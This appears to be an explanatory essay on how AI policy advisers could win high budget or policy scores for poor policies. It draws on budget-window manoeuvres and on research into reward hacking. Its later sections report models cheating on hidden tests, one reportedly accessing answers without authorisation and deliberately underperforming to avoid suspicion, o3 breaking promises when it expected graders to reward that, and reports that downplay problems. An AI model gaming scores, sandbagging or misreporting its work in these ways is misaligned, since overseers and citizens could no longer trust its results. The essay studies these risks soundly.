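With v and e both 1 and c zero, the formula gives one half, as in the example without tricks. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because value keeps rising even though the score becomes less and less useful for telling the top proposals apart. They assume that value varies more than error. If error varies more and tends to be high where value is low, the formula can turn negative. With v at 1, e at 4 and c at −1.5, it gives −0.25, so each extra point of score means a quarter of a point less value, even without a heavy tail.

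In the harmful case, errors have a heavy tail, and the proposals with the least value tend to have the largest errors. Value averages 1 and is never below zero. In one version, proposals scoring above a high threshold m have an average value of about 1/m². An official who accepts only scores above 10 would get proposals worth about 0.01 on average, far less than the average of 1 from choosing at random.

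Budget scores can contain very large errors. The Senate's change of baseline in 2025 moved a score more than 1,400 times as far as an earlier change to the due date for pension-insurance premiums. But these are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they don't show which row of the table describes budgeting.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance where further optimisation of a general-purpose AI system will start to do harm, so developers should limit optimisation. In the best-of-n example, the turning point depends on how common the trick is and how much it adds to the score, and the official can't see either from the scores. The paper also considers the harmful case a plausible default under strong optimisation. The formal results show that harm follows from certain relationships between value and error, but they don't establish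 that claim because they leave open how common those relationships are. Someone who could measure the true value of a few winners might notice the decline.

### When a partial score is safe

These models leave a lot out. Holmstrom and Milgrom study one worker who chooses how to divide effort and whose pay rises linearly with the measured result. Milesi-Ferretti's government weighs the consequences of getting caught, which matter less for an AI system that has no career or reputation to protect. The selection example applies most easily to AI because it does not depend on motives, but it assumes that the share of tricked proposals stays at one in fifty. If whoever writes the proposals learns from previous winners, that share will probably grow. Experiments on reward hacking test whether AI systems learn this way.

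A partial score is fairly safe when something else protects what it leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that commercial construction contracts often reward finishing on time, while home renovation contracts rarely do, although delays are common and disruptive. They suggest that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder can't easily earn the bonus by rushing. Similarly, ranking two bids by price is reasonable if both must supply the same tested vaccine. Ranking two child benefits by their ten-year cost is riskier, because they may differ most in how they affect the children later.

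It also helps if tricks are hard to use or easy to remove. Suppose reviewers caught nine in ten of the tricked proposals before the official chose, leaving about one in 500. With 1,000 proposals, a tricked one would win about 24 per cent of the time instead of 88, and the winner's average value would be about 1.8 instead of 0.63.

Reviewers would have to examine all 1,000 proposals to achieve this. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is making measurable work cheap much faster than people can expand their capacity to check it. They expect firms to use unchecked AI agents whose output meets the measured targets but not the purpose behind them. Their argument is theoretical, and better tools could make checking cheaper too. Officials who can't check 1,000 proposals could instead consider fewer. In the example, choosing from 30 with no screening gives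 a better average result than choosing from 1,000.

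## How could an AI adviser, or the officials using it, get a high score for a poor policy?

In the best-of-n example, some proposals contained a trick before the official began choosing among them. An AI adviser could write such proposals because a developer trained it on the score until it learned to, because an agency kept whichever adviser scored best, or because an official asked for a plan that hits a number. Only the official who asks for such a plan needs to care what the score is.

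### Training, selection and request

A developer trains an adviser on a score by having it write thousands of recommendations, running each through a scoring program, and adjusting the adviser to produce more of whatever scored well. A few drafts might happen to pay hospitals on October 1 instead of September 30, the last day of the budget window. Those drafts score better than otherwise identical ones, so the adviser becomes more likely to pick the later date, even if it has no concept of a budget window.

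*How AI Could Write Our Laws*, an essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, describes a similar design for lobbyists. One model would write small amendments, an economic model would estimate how much each would earn a client, and that estimate would be the reward for training the first model. Sanders and Schneier imagine millions or even billions of candidate amendments, and another program that predicts whether a human reader would notice what each one does. They present this as a possibility, and think the hard part is turning legal text into figures that an economic model can use. A developer could use a budget score as the reward instead of the client's profit.

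Choosing a system by its score can have the same effect, even if no system was trained on the score. Say a transport department compares two systems by how much their plans save in a year. The first system's plans save $10 million. The second's appear to save $12 million, but $4 million of that comes from postponing repairs to the following year, so the real saving is $8 million. The department keeps the second system. Nobody at the department or the developer had to intend this, and if other developers copy the product that sold, more of the systems on offer will recommend postponing repairs.

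Officials can also directly ask for a plan that costs nothing over ten years. Congressional drafters already adjust some policies to meet a target number, and an AI adviser could do this for them. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who uses AI regularly, warns that legislators are often building a case for something they already want to pass, and that chatbots tend to agree with their users. A more candid adviser might also list the plan's drawbacks, but the official could leave that list out of the briefing.

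### Budget moves as policy advice

Congress's manoeuvres depend on a ten-year window and on federal accounts. Most officials would judge advice by some other measure, often over a shorter period. The invented examples below apply the same manoeuvres to ordinary policy advice. They show what a partial score would reward, not what any AI system has done.

A housing ministry judges advice by how many homes builders finish within five years. Its adviser recommends building on a flood plain, where land is cheap and few neighbours will object. If a serious flood comes once in 30 years on average, the chance of one before the ministry evaluates the advice is about 16 per cent. Over the 60 years that people might live there, it is about 87 per cent.

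Calling a policy a pilot can lower its reported cost, just as a sunset does. Free bus travel for everyone under 25 might cost a government $300 million a year, or $3 billion over ten years. An adviser that proposes it as a two-year pilot can report a cost of $600 million, although ministers would find it hard to take the passes back. The pilot would also cover the whole country, whereas a real trial would probably leave some areas out so that officials could compare results.

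Some savings come from using up a reserve that no one measures. A railway that inspects its track every two years instead of every year spends less right away, and the trains may run just as well for a while because earlier maintenance left the track in good condition. Public trust can be used up in the same way. A tax office judged on this year's receipts could send alarming letters to people who probably owe nothing. Some would pay, but others would learn to ignore the office's letters, including the accurate ones.

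An adviser can also make a policy look better by choosing a favourable comparison, much as the Senate did with its baseline in 2025. Suppose 1,000 unemployed people join a training scheme and 450 find work within a year, when 400 would have found work anyway. The scheme created 50 jobs, but the adviser can make it appear to have created 450 by assuming that nobody would have found work without it.

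The last way is to shift costs onto people whose losses the score leaves out. Suppose a benefits office asks how to cut its running costs, and the adviser suggests making applicants gather documents that staff used to look up. The office saves $10 million. If 500,000 applicants each spend three more hours on the form, and they value their time at $15 an hour, they lose $22.5 million worth of time. Some would give up, and the benefits they never received might count as a further saving.

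A careful reader could spot the false pilot and the flattering comparison in the plan itself, because both change the score without changing the policy. The other examples mostly neglect harms that the score leaves out. The homes and the lower running costs are real, so the ministry would need separate information about floods or applicants' time to see what was wrong.

### A $10 billion benefit that scores at zero

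These moves are more powerful in combination. An official wants a benefit that costs $10 billion a year and has nothing to pay for it with. A permanent version that starts at once would score at $100 billion over ten years. The adviser makes four changes:

| Change | Effect on the score | Ten-year score |
|---|---|---|
| Start the benefit in year three | −$20 billion | $80 billion |
| End it after year six | −$40 billion | $40 billion |
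| Move a $5 billion payment from year ten to year eleven | −$5 billion | $35 billion |
| Add $35 billion of temporary revenue that reverses after year ten | −$35 billion | $0 |

The temporary revenue could come from something like pension smoothing. Over twenty years, and ignoring interest, the package looks quite different. Positive numbers are costs, in billions of dollars:

| Part of the package | Years 1 to 10 | Years 11 to 20 | Twenty years |
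|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit in years three to six | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Payment shift | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Temporary revenue | −35 | 35 | 0 |
| **Total as written** | **0** | **40** | **40** |
| Extending the benefit from year seven | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| **Total if extended** | **40** | **140** | **180** |

Even if the benefit ends on schedule, it costs the government $40 billion, because the offsets disappear after the window closes. If Congress extends it, families receive it for 18 of the 20 years and it costs $180 billion, none of which the offsets cover.

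An adviser would not need to plan all four changes in advance, because each improves the score by itself and training could reward them one at a time. Each also has a respectable explanation, such as the time it takes to set up a new programme or the value of a trial period, so a reviewer who asked about each change separately might always get a reasonable answer.

In a reconciliation bill, the package would violate the Byrd rule because both offsets add to the deficit after year ten. An adviser also scored on that test would have to find different offsets. It could keep trying variations until one passed, though some of those might pay for the benefit properly.

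### Testing drafts before the scorer sees them

Committee staff already revise proposals after getting informal estimates from CBO, but CBO's analysts have limited time. They published 779 cost estimates in 2025 on top of this informal help (CBO 2026). AI could let staff write many more versions of a bill, and their own scoring model would let them test each one before asking CBO.

Some scoring tools are already public. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Our Mission* describes interactive tools that let people test policy ideas "in a sandbox" before anyone drafts a bill. The group also estimates the effects of detailed options for policymakers, and keeps each policymaker's identity private unless they have taken a public position. CBO (2026) planned to publish more modelling tools and source code during the year, and it gives Budget Committee staff a tool for calculating the interest cost of a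 proposal. Outsiders can use a published model to search for its gaps as well as to check it.

Where no public model exists, someone could build an imitation by training an AI system on past bills and CBO's estimates of them. The imitation's mistakes would limit its use for gaming. If staff tested 5,000 drafts and sent CBO the five with the best scores, they would tend to pick drafts that the imitation had scored too generously, and CBO would correct some of those errors. But if the imitation had accurately learned that payments after year ten do not count, CBO would not correct a timing shift that used this rule. Searching against an imitation is therefore most useful for finding costs that the official rules leave out.

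The same kind of model can expose those costs. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, has used AI to break the US tax code into separate provisions and link them to tax forms. In RAND's *Breaking Down the Federal Budget* (2026), the economist Jeffrey Wenger explains that its budget model can analyse a tax cut both as written and as if Congress will extend it.

RAND also modelled the effects over 25 years of a bipartisan plan to match the retirement savings of workers whose employers offer no savings scheme. Wenger reports that the plan would pay for itself, because more people would retire with savings and fewer would depend on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. A ten-year score would miss most of that. The finding depends on decades of investment returns and how retirees would behave, so it is less certain than a ten-year cost. An official could use such a model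 to show voters a bill's long-run effects, or to find the expiry date that hides the most of them.

### How legislatures and agencies use AI now

The closest documented case to an AI system writing legislation to fit a budget rule is a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot". In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, the main conservative caucus in the House, used it to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the committee built the tool to search documents and write legislation that complies with the Byrd rule. According to a summary of the plan quoted in the article, the aim was to "generate compliant legislative text and preempt Democrat challenges".

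The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, had already found that several of the plan's policies broke the Byrd rule, and Republicans removed them from the 2025 tax bill, according to Deseret News (2026). The tool was meant to find wording that would pass. Drafting a bill to follow a rule is proper, and human staff do it all the time. But the Byrd rule is meant to keep provisions out of reconciliation if their effect on the budget is only incidental. If new wording gets such a provision through without changing what it does, the tool has helped its users satisfy the rule without serving the rule's purpose. The published accounts do not show whether this happened, and they describe the tool as checking compliance with a rule, not lowering a cost estimate.

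Ordinary chatbots are much more common. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, cites a Politico investigation that found House staff and outside groups were drafting bills with Claude and ChatGPT. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting told Politico that using AI was becoming routine. A person who has advised the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into legal text, said the office spent longer fixing AI drafts than it would take to write the bills itself.

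That office was already busy. It prepared 30,494 bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced. In the first session of the current Congress it had 78 attorneys, and 58 per cent of them had less than ten years' experience there. Most of the work on those bills was done before AI drafting became common, so the count does not measure AI's effect, but it suggests that the office has little time to look for a misleading expiry date among a large number of new drafts. Its main job is also to get the legal text right rather than to judge the policy.

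The Senate had more restrictive rules. McDaniel (2026) reported in September that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced products (*As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools*).

The Congressional Research Service tested AI on a backlog of bill summaries, and less than 3 per cent of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). The service asked for $1.6 million, partly to obtain a specialised model, so the failures may be due more to its tools than to the limits of AI. Its parent body, the Library of Congress, separately sought $5.4 million for an AI platform to help analyse legislative data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

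The share of state legislative staff who said they used AI at work rose from 20 per cent in 2024 to 44 per cent in 2025. Pluribus News (2025) noted that most states had no official policy on its use by staff. Will Clark of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which ran the survey, told the newsletter State of the Art that the true figure was probably higher, because the survey counted only people "willing to admit" it.

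Many of these legislators have few staff, and AI gives them help they would otherwise lack. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) describes Kent Roe, a part-time legislator in South Dakota, who asks the chatbot Grok to give draft bills a "constitutional stress test". Roe sometimes runs a prompt "ten times or a hundred times over" to find the right answer. Repeating a prompt is a sensible way to catch errors if the answers can be checked against something else. But a legislator who kept the one answer in a hundred that best supported the bill would be selecting for agreement. Priestley uses AI to check lobbyists' claims during hearings and told The Economist that it had helped her catch some of them lying.

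In July 2025, Virginia's governor at the time, Glenn Youngkin, told state agencies to use AI software from Vulcan Technologies as part of an effort to cut regulation by a third, as McQue reports. The software looks for contradictions and redundant rules and suggests changes, which the agencies must approve, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?*. Such a goal is a partial score, because it counts the rules that agencies remove but not the harm those rules prevented. An agency that ran out of redundant rules before reaching a third would have a reason to cut useful ones. Neither article reports that this happened.

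No one appears to have publicly documented a case of officials using AI to game a budget score, or of an AI adviser gaming one unprompted. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, because staff do most of their drafting in private and do not have to disclose the tools they use. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes a Brazilian municipality whose legislators passed a bill in 2023 without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

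### More complicated bills

Sanders and Schneier expect AI to make laws longer and more detailed, which they think Congress already has reasons to want. One study they cite found that significant laws passed between 1993 and 2014 were 65 per cent more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, presumably because legislators did not trust the other side to fill in the details. In 2024 the Supreme Court also took away much of federal agencies' freedom to interpret vague laws, which adds to the pressure on Congress to be specific. Until now, a shortage of skilled drafters has limited how much detail a bill can contain. AI could ease that shortage, because a single system can write competently about subjects as different as crop machinery and street lighting.

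A longer bill is harder to score because it has more dates, exceptions and transitional rules. A scorer would need much longer to examine a bill with a hundred provisions like the one Congress used in 2015 to move the premium date, and some of those provisions might interact in ways that no sponsor intended.

Sanders and Schneier point out that AI can also help with checking, for example by finding a term that a bill uses inconsistently. They report that the House Clerk's office began using AI in 2024 to speed up work on cost estimates. They also think the risks of AI-written law are not dramatically different from those of laws that people write with lobbyists' help. That seems right about the kinds of provision involved, but the number could still change a lot. The earlier essay argues that AI's main benefit to lobbyists would be scale.

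### A search through two billion policies

An experiment by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) shows what an automated search for policies can look like. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, they looked for ways to reduce three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For political manipulation alone they had 31 possible measures, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. Any combination of these could form a policy, so there were 2³¹ options, or just over two billion.

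They scored each combination with a formula whose simplified form is

F = αM − βC + γD.

M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is public support, while α, β and γ are their weights. To estimate M, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as though the measures were in force. A model then rated how severe and widespread the harm was before and after. The research team rated the costs, and members of the public had rated how much they wanted each measure.

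The search used a genetic algorithm, a method loosely based on evolution. It started with random combinations of measures, mixed the measures of those that scored well, and occasionally added or dropped a measure at random. It kept the three best combinations from each round and stopped when new rounds no longer produced a higher score. One run took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180.

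The choice of weights changed the recommendations considerably. These are averages across the three harms, and severity is on a five-point scale:

| What the score counted | Measures recommended | Fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and public support equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm and cost | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and public support | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

When the score counted only harm, the search recommended eight more measures than when it also counted cost, and these added 0.09 points of improvement. Any measure that reduced harm slightly improved the score, however expensive it was. In the runs that ignored cost, 67 per cent of the results included at least one measure that the team considered legally or technically impossible, such as a government ban on using AI to misrepresent facts.

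Whenever cost had any weight, the program removed impossible measures before the search began. The 67 per cent figure therefore shows that the search would use such measures if nothing stopped it, but it does not show that counting cost in the score would have been enough to stop it. Barnett and colleagues recommend excluding impossible measures outright.

The experiment also shows how a search can depend on a substitute for the real goal. The score measured how harmful people would think a situation was, not how much harm a policy would prevent. The model's severity ratings matched people's fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement), but both the model and the people were rating stories. A policy that makes for a reassuring story could outscore one that works better in practice, and a longer search would find more policies like that.

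Barnett and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept that could suggest options for people to examine, and they published the weights so that users could see the trade-offs. They did not set out to test gaming, and nobody used the results to make policy. But an official could keep changing the weights until a favourite policy came out on top, then present the result as an objective ranking.

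### Who answers for the score?

If the $180 billion package became law, everyone involved could point to its score of zero. The official could say independent analysts had produced the number. The company behind the adviser could say its system had met the official's request. The scorer could say it had followed its rules and estimated the bill as written. These statements would all be true, but they wouldn't explain why the government was paying for a benefit that was supposed to cost nothing.

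Politicians already use neutral officials in this way. Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) describes how the growing use of reconciliation has put political pressure on the parliamentarian, an unelected adviser whose role was never meant to carry political influence. When a provision fails, its sponsors can blame the parliamentarian instead of the Senate's rules or their own drafting. A score is even more convenient because it looks like a fact about the policy rather than a person's ruling.

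An AI adviser makes the problem worse in one way, because voters cannot remove it. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer and consultant, told McQue that people cannot hold an AI system to account because it cannot explain why it chose its words. Current systems can give reasons when asked, but those may not be the reasons that produced the advice. An adviser trained on a budget score might defend a late payment date by citing the hospitals' accounting needs, even if it chose the date to improve the score.

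Colin Raby, one of the first AI specialists to work in Congress, told the Washington Examiner that legislatures remain responsible for what they do with an AI assessment. That formal rule is clear enough, but it is easier to apply in some cases than in others. An official who asked for a benefit with no ten-year cost chose the target and can fairly be questioned about the result. If training taught the adviser to prefer late payments, the developer chose the scoring program and could have checked what it rewarded. Blame is hardest to assign when an agency bought the system with the best average score, because the people who chose it may never have read its recommendations and the official who later followed one may not have known how they chose the system.

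## Do AI systems exploit scores in practice?

To delay a hospital payment because it improves a budget score, an AI adviser has to find the exploit and have some tendency to prefer it. Experiments give strong evidence that AI systems can find exploits in rules, at least when someone asks them to or rewards them for it. There is good but narrower evidence that training can make a model favour whatever grades its work. There is almost no evidence on whether AI policy advisers exploit scores in ordinary use, because the experiments cover simulated economies, tax law and computer programming.

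### Simulated taxpayers who moved their income

One of the oldest of these experiments is also the most similar to a timing shift. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated an economy in which four or ten AI taxpayers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, an AI planner sets the tax rate for every income bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the taxpayers. The planner and the taxpayers learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and gradually favour those that earn more reward. A taxpayer's reward rises with after-tax income and falls with work, while the planner's reward is a formula for social welfare.

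The taxpayers with high incomes learned to avoid tax, though nobody had programmed them to. They earned more in some years and less in others, which put more of their income in brackets with low rates. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent on anything above that. A taxpayer who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins in tax, but one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 coins in the second pays 50. If the two rates were swapped, the steady earner would pay 20 coins and the uneven one would still pay 50. This may be why Zheng and colleagues saw no such avoidance under a version of the US federal tax schedule, in which rates rise with income.

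Congress and these taxpayers both gain from a boundary between accounting periods, although Congress's timing shifts leave the total unchanged and the taxpayers did pay less overall.

The planner did well on the measure it was trained to maximise, even with taxpayers working against it. Zheng and colleagues compared its tax rates with those from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four taxpayers, the planner did over 8 per cent better than the formula on a welfare measure that gives more weight to people on low incomes. When trained instead to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, it did over 12 per cent better on that measure. With ten taxpayers, the gains were 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent.

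The experiment could not show whether the planner was gaming its formula, because the formula also defined a good tax policy. The choice of formula could change which policy ranked higher. Saez's rates always beat the US schedule on the low-income measure, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity. Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation of the planner's tax schedules. They also warned that someone might one day rig a larger version to widen inequality and present the result as the computer's finding.

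An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), reported a 16 per cent gain in the balance between equality and productivity, and its simulated taxpayers were already shifting income between periods. When the team tested the planner's tax rates on paid human participants, the rates did about as well as Saez's on that balance and better on welfare weighted towards low incomes. Even so, the 2021 paper describes the results as a first step that is not ready for real policy.

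Later work made this kind of search much easier. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gave the planner's job to two ordinary language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The language model read a description of the simulation and a list of the policies already tried, with their results, then proposed another. Across three simulations, it needed far fewer trials than the AI Economist's method to find good policies. In two of the three, the AI Economist did no better than a very simple program that mostly repeated the best option so far and occasionally tried another at random. An official with a scoring program could therefore search for high-scoring policies without training a special system.

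### Asking language models for tax strategies

Real tax law is a harder test than a simulated economy, and people have spent decades looking for gaps in it. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) collects 36 known strategies for reducing US tax. Of these, 29 come from an IRS register of abusive schemes and similar transactions, and two more exploit flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax law. Ten of the 36 defer tax to a later year, which is the taxpayer's equivalent of a timing shift. Most of the others use the wording of the law to avoid the tax altogether.

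Each strategy took a tax expert at least nine hours to write out and check. The team also changed one step in each to make a version that could not work. They then asked three leading models of the time whether the strategies would achieve their goals under two legal standards. A strategy is viable if it has a reasonable legal basis, which may protect the taxpayer from penalties, and correct if it would also hold up in court. The table shows how many of the 36 each model accepted when given the text of the law but no expert analysis.

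| Question | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the known strategy viable? | 35 | 35 | 34 |
| Is the known strategy correct? | 26 | 22 | 31 |
| Is the broken strategy viable? | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Is the broken strategy correct? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An expert would have rejected every broken strategy under both standards, but the models accepted between a third and just over half of them as viable. The zeros in the last row are less reassuring than they look because the team had kept rewriting the broken strategies until none of these three models called them correct. When judging earlier drafts, the models had often made unwarranted assumptions that would let a broken strategy succeed.

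The team also asked two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5, to invent strategies. Each prompt supplied the relevant law, a client's circumstances and a goal. The expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 attempts would work, along with 7 of Claude 3.5's. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It pairs a loss with a matching gain, and uses the order of events within a year to give the client most of the loss and other people most of the gain. The team searched court decisions and IRS documents and did not find it, but a private adviser could have used it without publishing it.

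If every attempt had o1-preview's average 31 per cent chance of working, five independent attempts would have an 84 per cent chance of producing at least one that worked, but someone would still have to pick it out. When the team asked o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 to grade the invented strategies, their grades correlated poorly with the expert's, at between 0.30 and 0.48. Claude 4 graded half of the strategies higher than the expert did. An agency that used a model like this to grade policy proposals would risk rewarding plans that only sounded workable.

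These models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Current ones would probably find more strategies, and may also reject more bad ones. Llama 3.3, a less capable model that the team used for comparison, accepted 31 of the 36 broken strategies as viable, so the tendency to agree seems to weaken as models improve. But the study tests only whether models can find ways to reduce tax when asked, not whether they would look for them unprompted.

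In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated part of the law into rules that a computer can search. Their prototype models a multinational company that earns fixed revenue from a patent in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. The company can set up subsidiaries in various countries, including Bermuda, and license the patent from one to another. The program samples thousands of arrangements and compares the profit left after tax. Since the underlying business is the same each time, a large difference in profit points to a difference in legal structure.

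Two provisions of Dutch tax law appeared far more often in the most profitable arrangements than in the others. Further analysis recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The prototype only rediscovered a famous scheme, using a small selection of laws that included the ones behind it. Its main bottleneck was translating legal text into formal rules, because the language models of the time made too many mistakes. That would be less of an obstacle with a budget score if the scorer had already published its model as code.

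### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A model that finds a loophole on request is doing what its user wants, whereas in reward hacking, an AI system earns a high score in training or testing in a way its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high score and acts on the answer. Meinke's example of hacking without seeking is a well-known program that learned to spin a boat in circles because this earned a high reward, although it had no concept of reward. A model might also seek reward without hacking if it considers cheating on a programming test, decides that the grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly.

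An adviser that recommends delaying payments only because such drafts scored well in training is reward hacking. An adviser that also works out that the scoring program stops after year ten, and plans around that, is reward-seeking as well. Extending the window to eleven years would probably stop the first adviser from gaining by the delay once its developer had retrained it, but the second might move the payment to year twelve.

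Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes reward hacking as routine in current systems, such as writing a program that gives a test's expected answers without solving the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model used its interim submissions to learn about tests that were supposed to be hidden, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. This ranking comes from difficult test tasks, so it does not show how often models cheat in everyday use, which is harder to establish.

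Some attempts may also escape detection. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a test, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. A scorer who checked only suspiciously good results would miss an adviser that did the same.

### Teaching a model what its grader likes

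A model that serves its users and one that pleases its grader behave the same when users and grader want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore tested how a model responds to conflicting preferences. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies cannot simply imitate a described behaviour. Both copies then do the same task, and any difference in their behaviour shows which party the model tends to follow.

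Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise the test. The team also had to give the two parties opposite preferences, because models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing when the documents covered only one party.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed only at improving its abilities. In one programming task, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish. The table shows how often it did so:

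| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty changed this rate more. This suggests that the model's honesty had come to depend on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

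Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 programming tests involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Late versions of o3 followed the grader's supposed preferences more than early ones did, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. On average, the grader's supposed preferences shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests. Learning to exploit particular tests may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general.

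These results are strong evidence about the models and tasks tested, but the o3 versions had no safety training and were not the model OpenAI released. The tests also covered only programming. Unnoticed differences between the sets of documents could have affected the results.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. It compared published versions of the model from before and after a similar kind of training. This was a project for a short course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the training need not produce reward-seeking in every model.

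Olmo 3 can still learn to exploit a test. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2026 experiment in which training Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models on programming problems consistently led to reward hacking. Together, the two Olmo experiments suggest that a model can learn to exploit a flawed score without generally favouring its grader, although their training differed.

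Developers can also use training to encourage better behaviour. OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial traits improved its models' behaviour more broadly, and that scores for those traits rose from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 Thinking a year later. A developer could add similar training to a scored adviser, but these results do not show whether that training or the incentive to score well would affect its advice more if the two conflicted.

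### How training spreads habits that nobody scored

Training can change a model's habits even when the scoring program doesn't measure them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple simulated learner that was rewarded only for the quality of its actions. Training made another trait more common when the researchers arranged for it to appear more often among the better actions, and less common when they arranged for it to appear more often among the worse ones. Training could not increase the trait if none of the learner's actions showed it at the start.

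This is a plausible way for an adviser to learn neglect. Suppose half of its drafts mention benefits that arrive after ten years. Those drafts tend to recommend more spending, so they average a score of 4 while the others average 6. In a simplified form of training, each round copies drafts in proportion to their scores:

| Round of training | Drafts that mention long-run benefits |
|---|---|
| Start | 50% |
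| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 2% |

The scoring program has no rule against mentioning long-run benefits, and the adviser never has to decide to hide them. Manipulation can spread in the same way. If one draft in fifty uses a timing shift that raises its score from 4 to 6, more than half the drafts will use it after ten rounds. In the earlier best-of-n example, that share stayed at one in fifty.

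Researchers are only beginning to measure these effects in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several kinds of training. The researchers argue that the debate about why traits spread still relies mainly on qualitative arguments. Developers can use the framework to study how an adviser picks up a bad habit, but the paper is not evidence that any adviser has done so.

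*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. One reason to expect this, given by Højmark and colleagues, is that working out what the grader rewards is useful on almost any task, while a particular trick may work on only one. If the argument is right, a developer who trains an adviser on many different scores to stop it from exploiting any one of them could encourage it to study the grader instead. So far the argument rests mainly on the mathematical model, and real training may behave differently.

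### Reports that overstate their results

Officials usually receive policy advice as a written report, so an adviser can also do well by exaggerating in it. Redwood Research lists downplaying problems among the unintended things that current models routinely do to score well.

Suppose an AI adviser tests a job subsidy in ten simulations, and employment rises in only two of them. If its report describes only those two, a grader who reads only that report may score it above an honest one. Someone who looked at all ten simulations would notice the omission.

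*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research ability use narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify. Policy advice is rarely that easy to check. A minister can find out fairly quickly whether a bill moves a payment date, but not whether a new school programme will raise earnings in 20 years. An adviser's record on checkable tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how far to trust its longer forecasts.

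### From programming tests to policy advice

Researchers would most expect to find reward-seeking in programming. Højmark and colleagues chose it partly because programming tasks often contain clear signs of what the grader checks, and because developers train models heavily on them. They also treat reward-seeking as dependent on the setting. A model trained mainly on people's ratings of conversations might be more sensitive to what a reader would like to hear.

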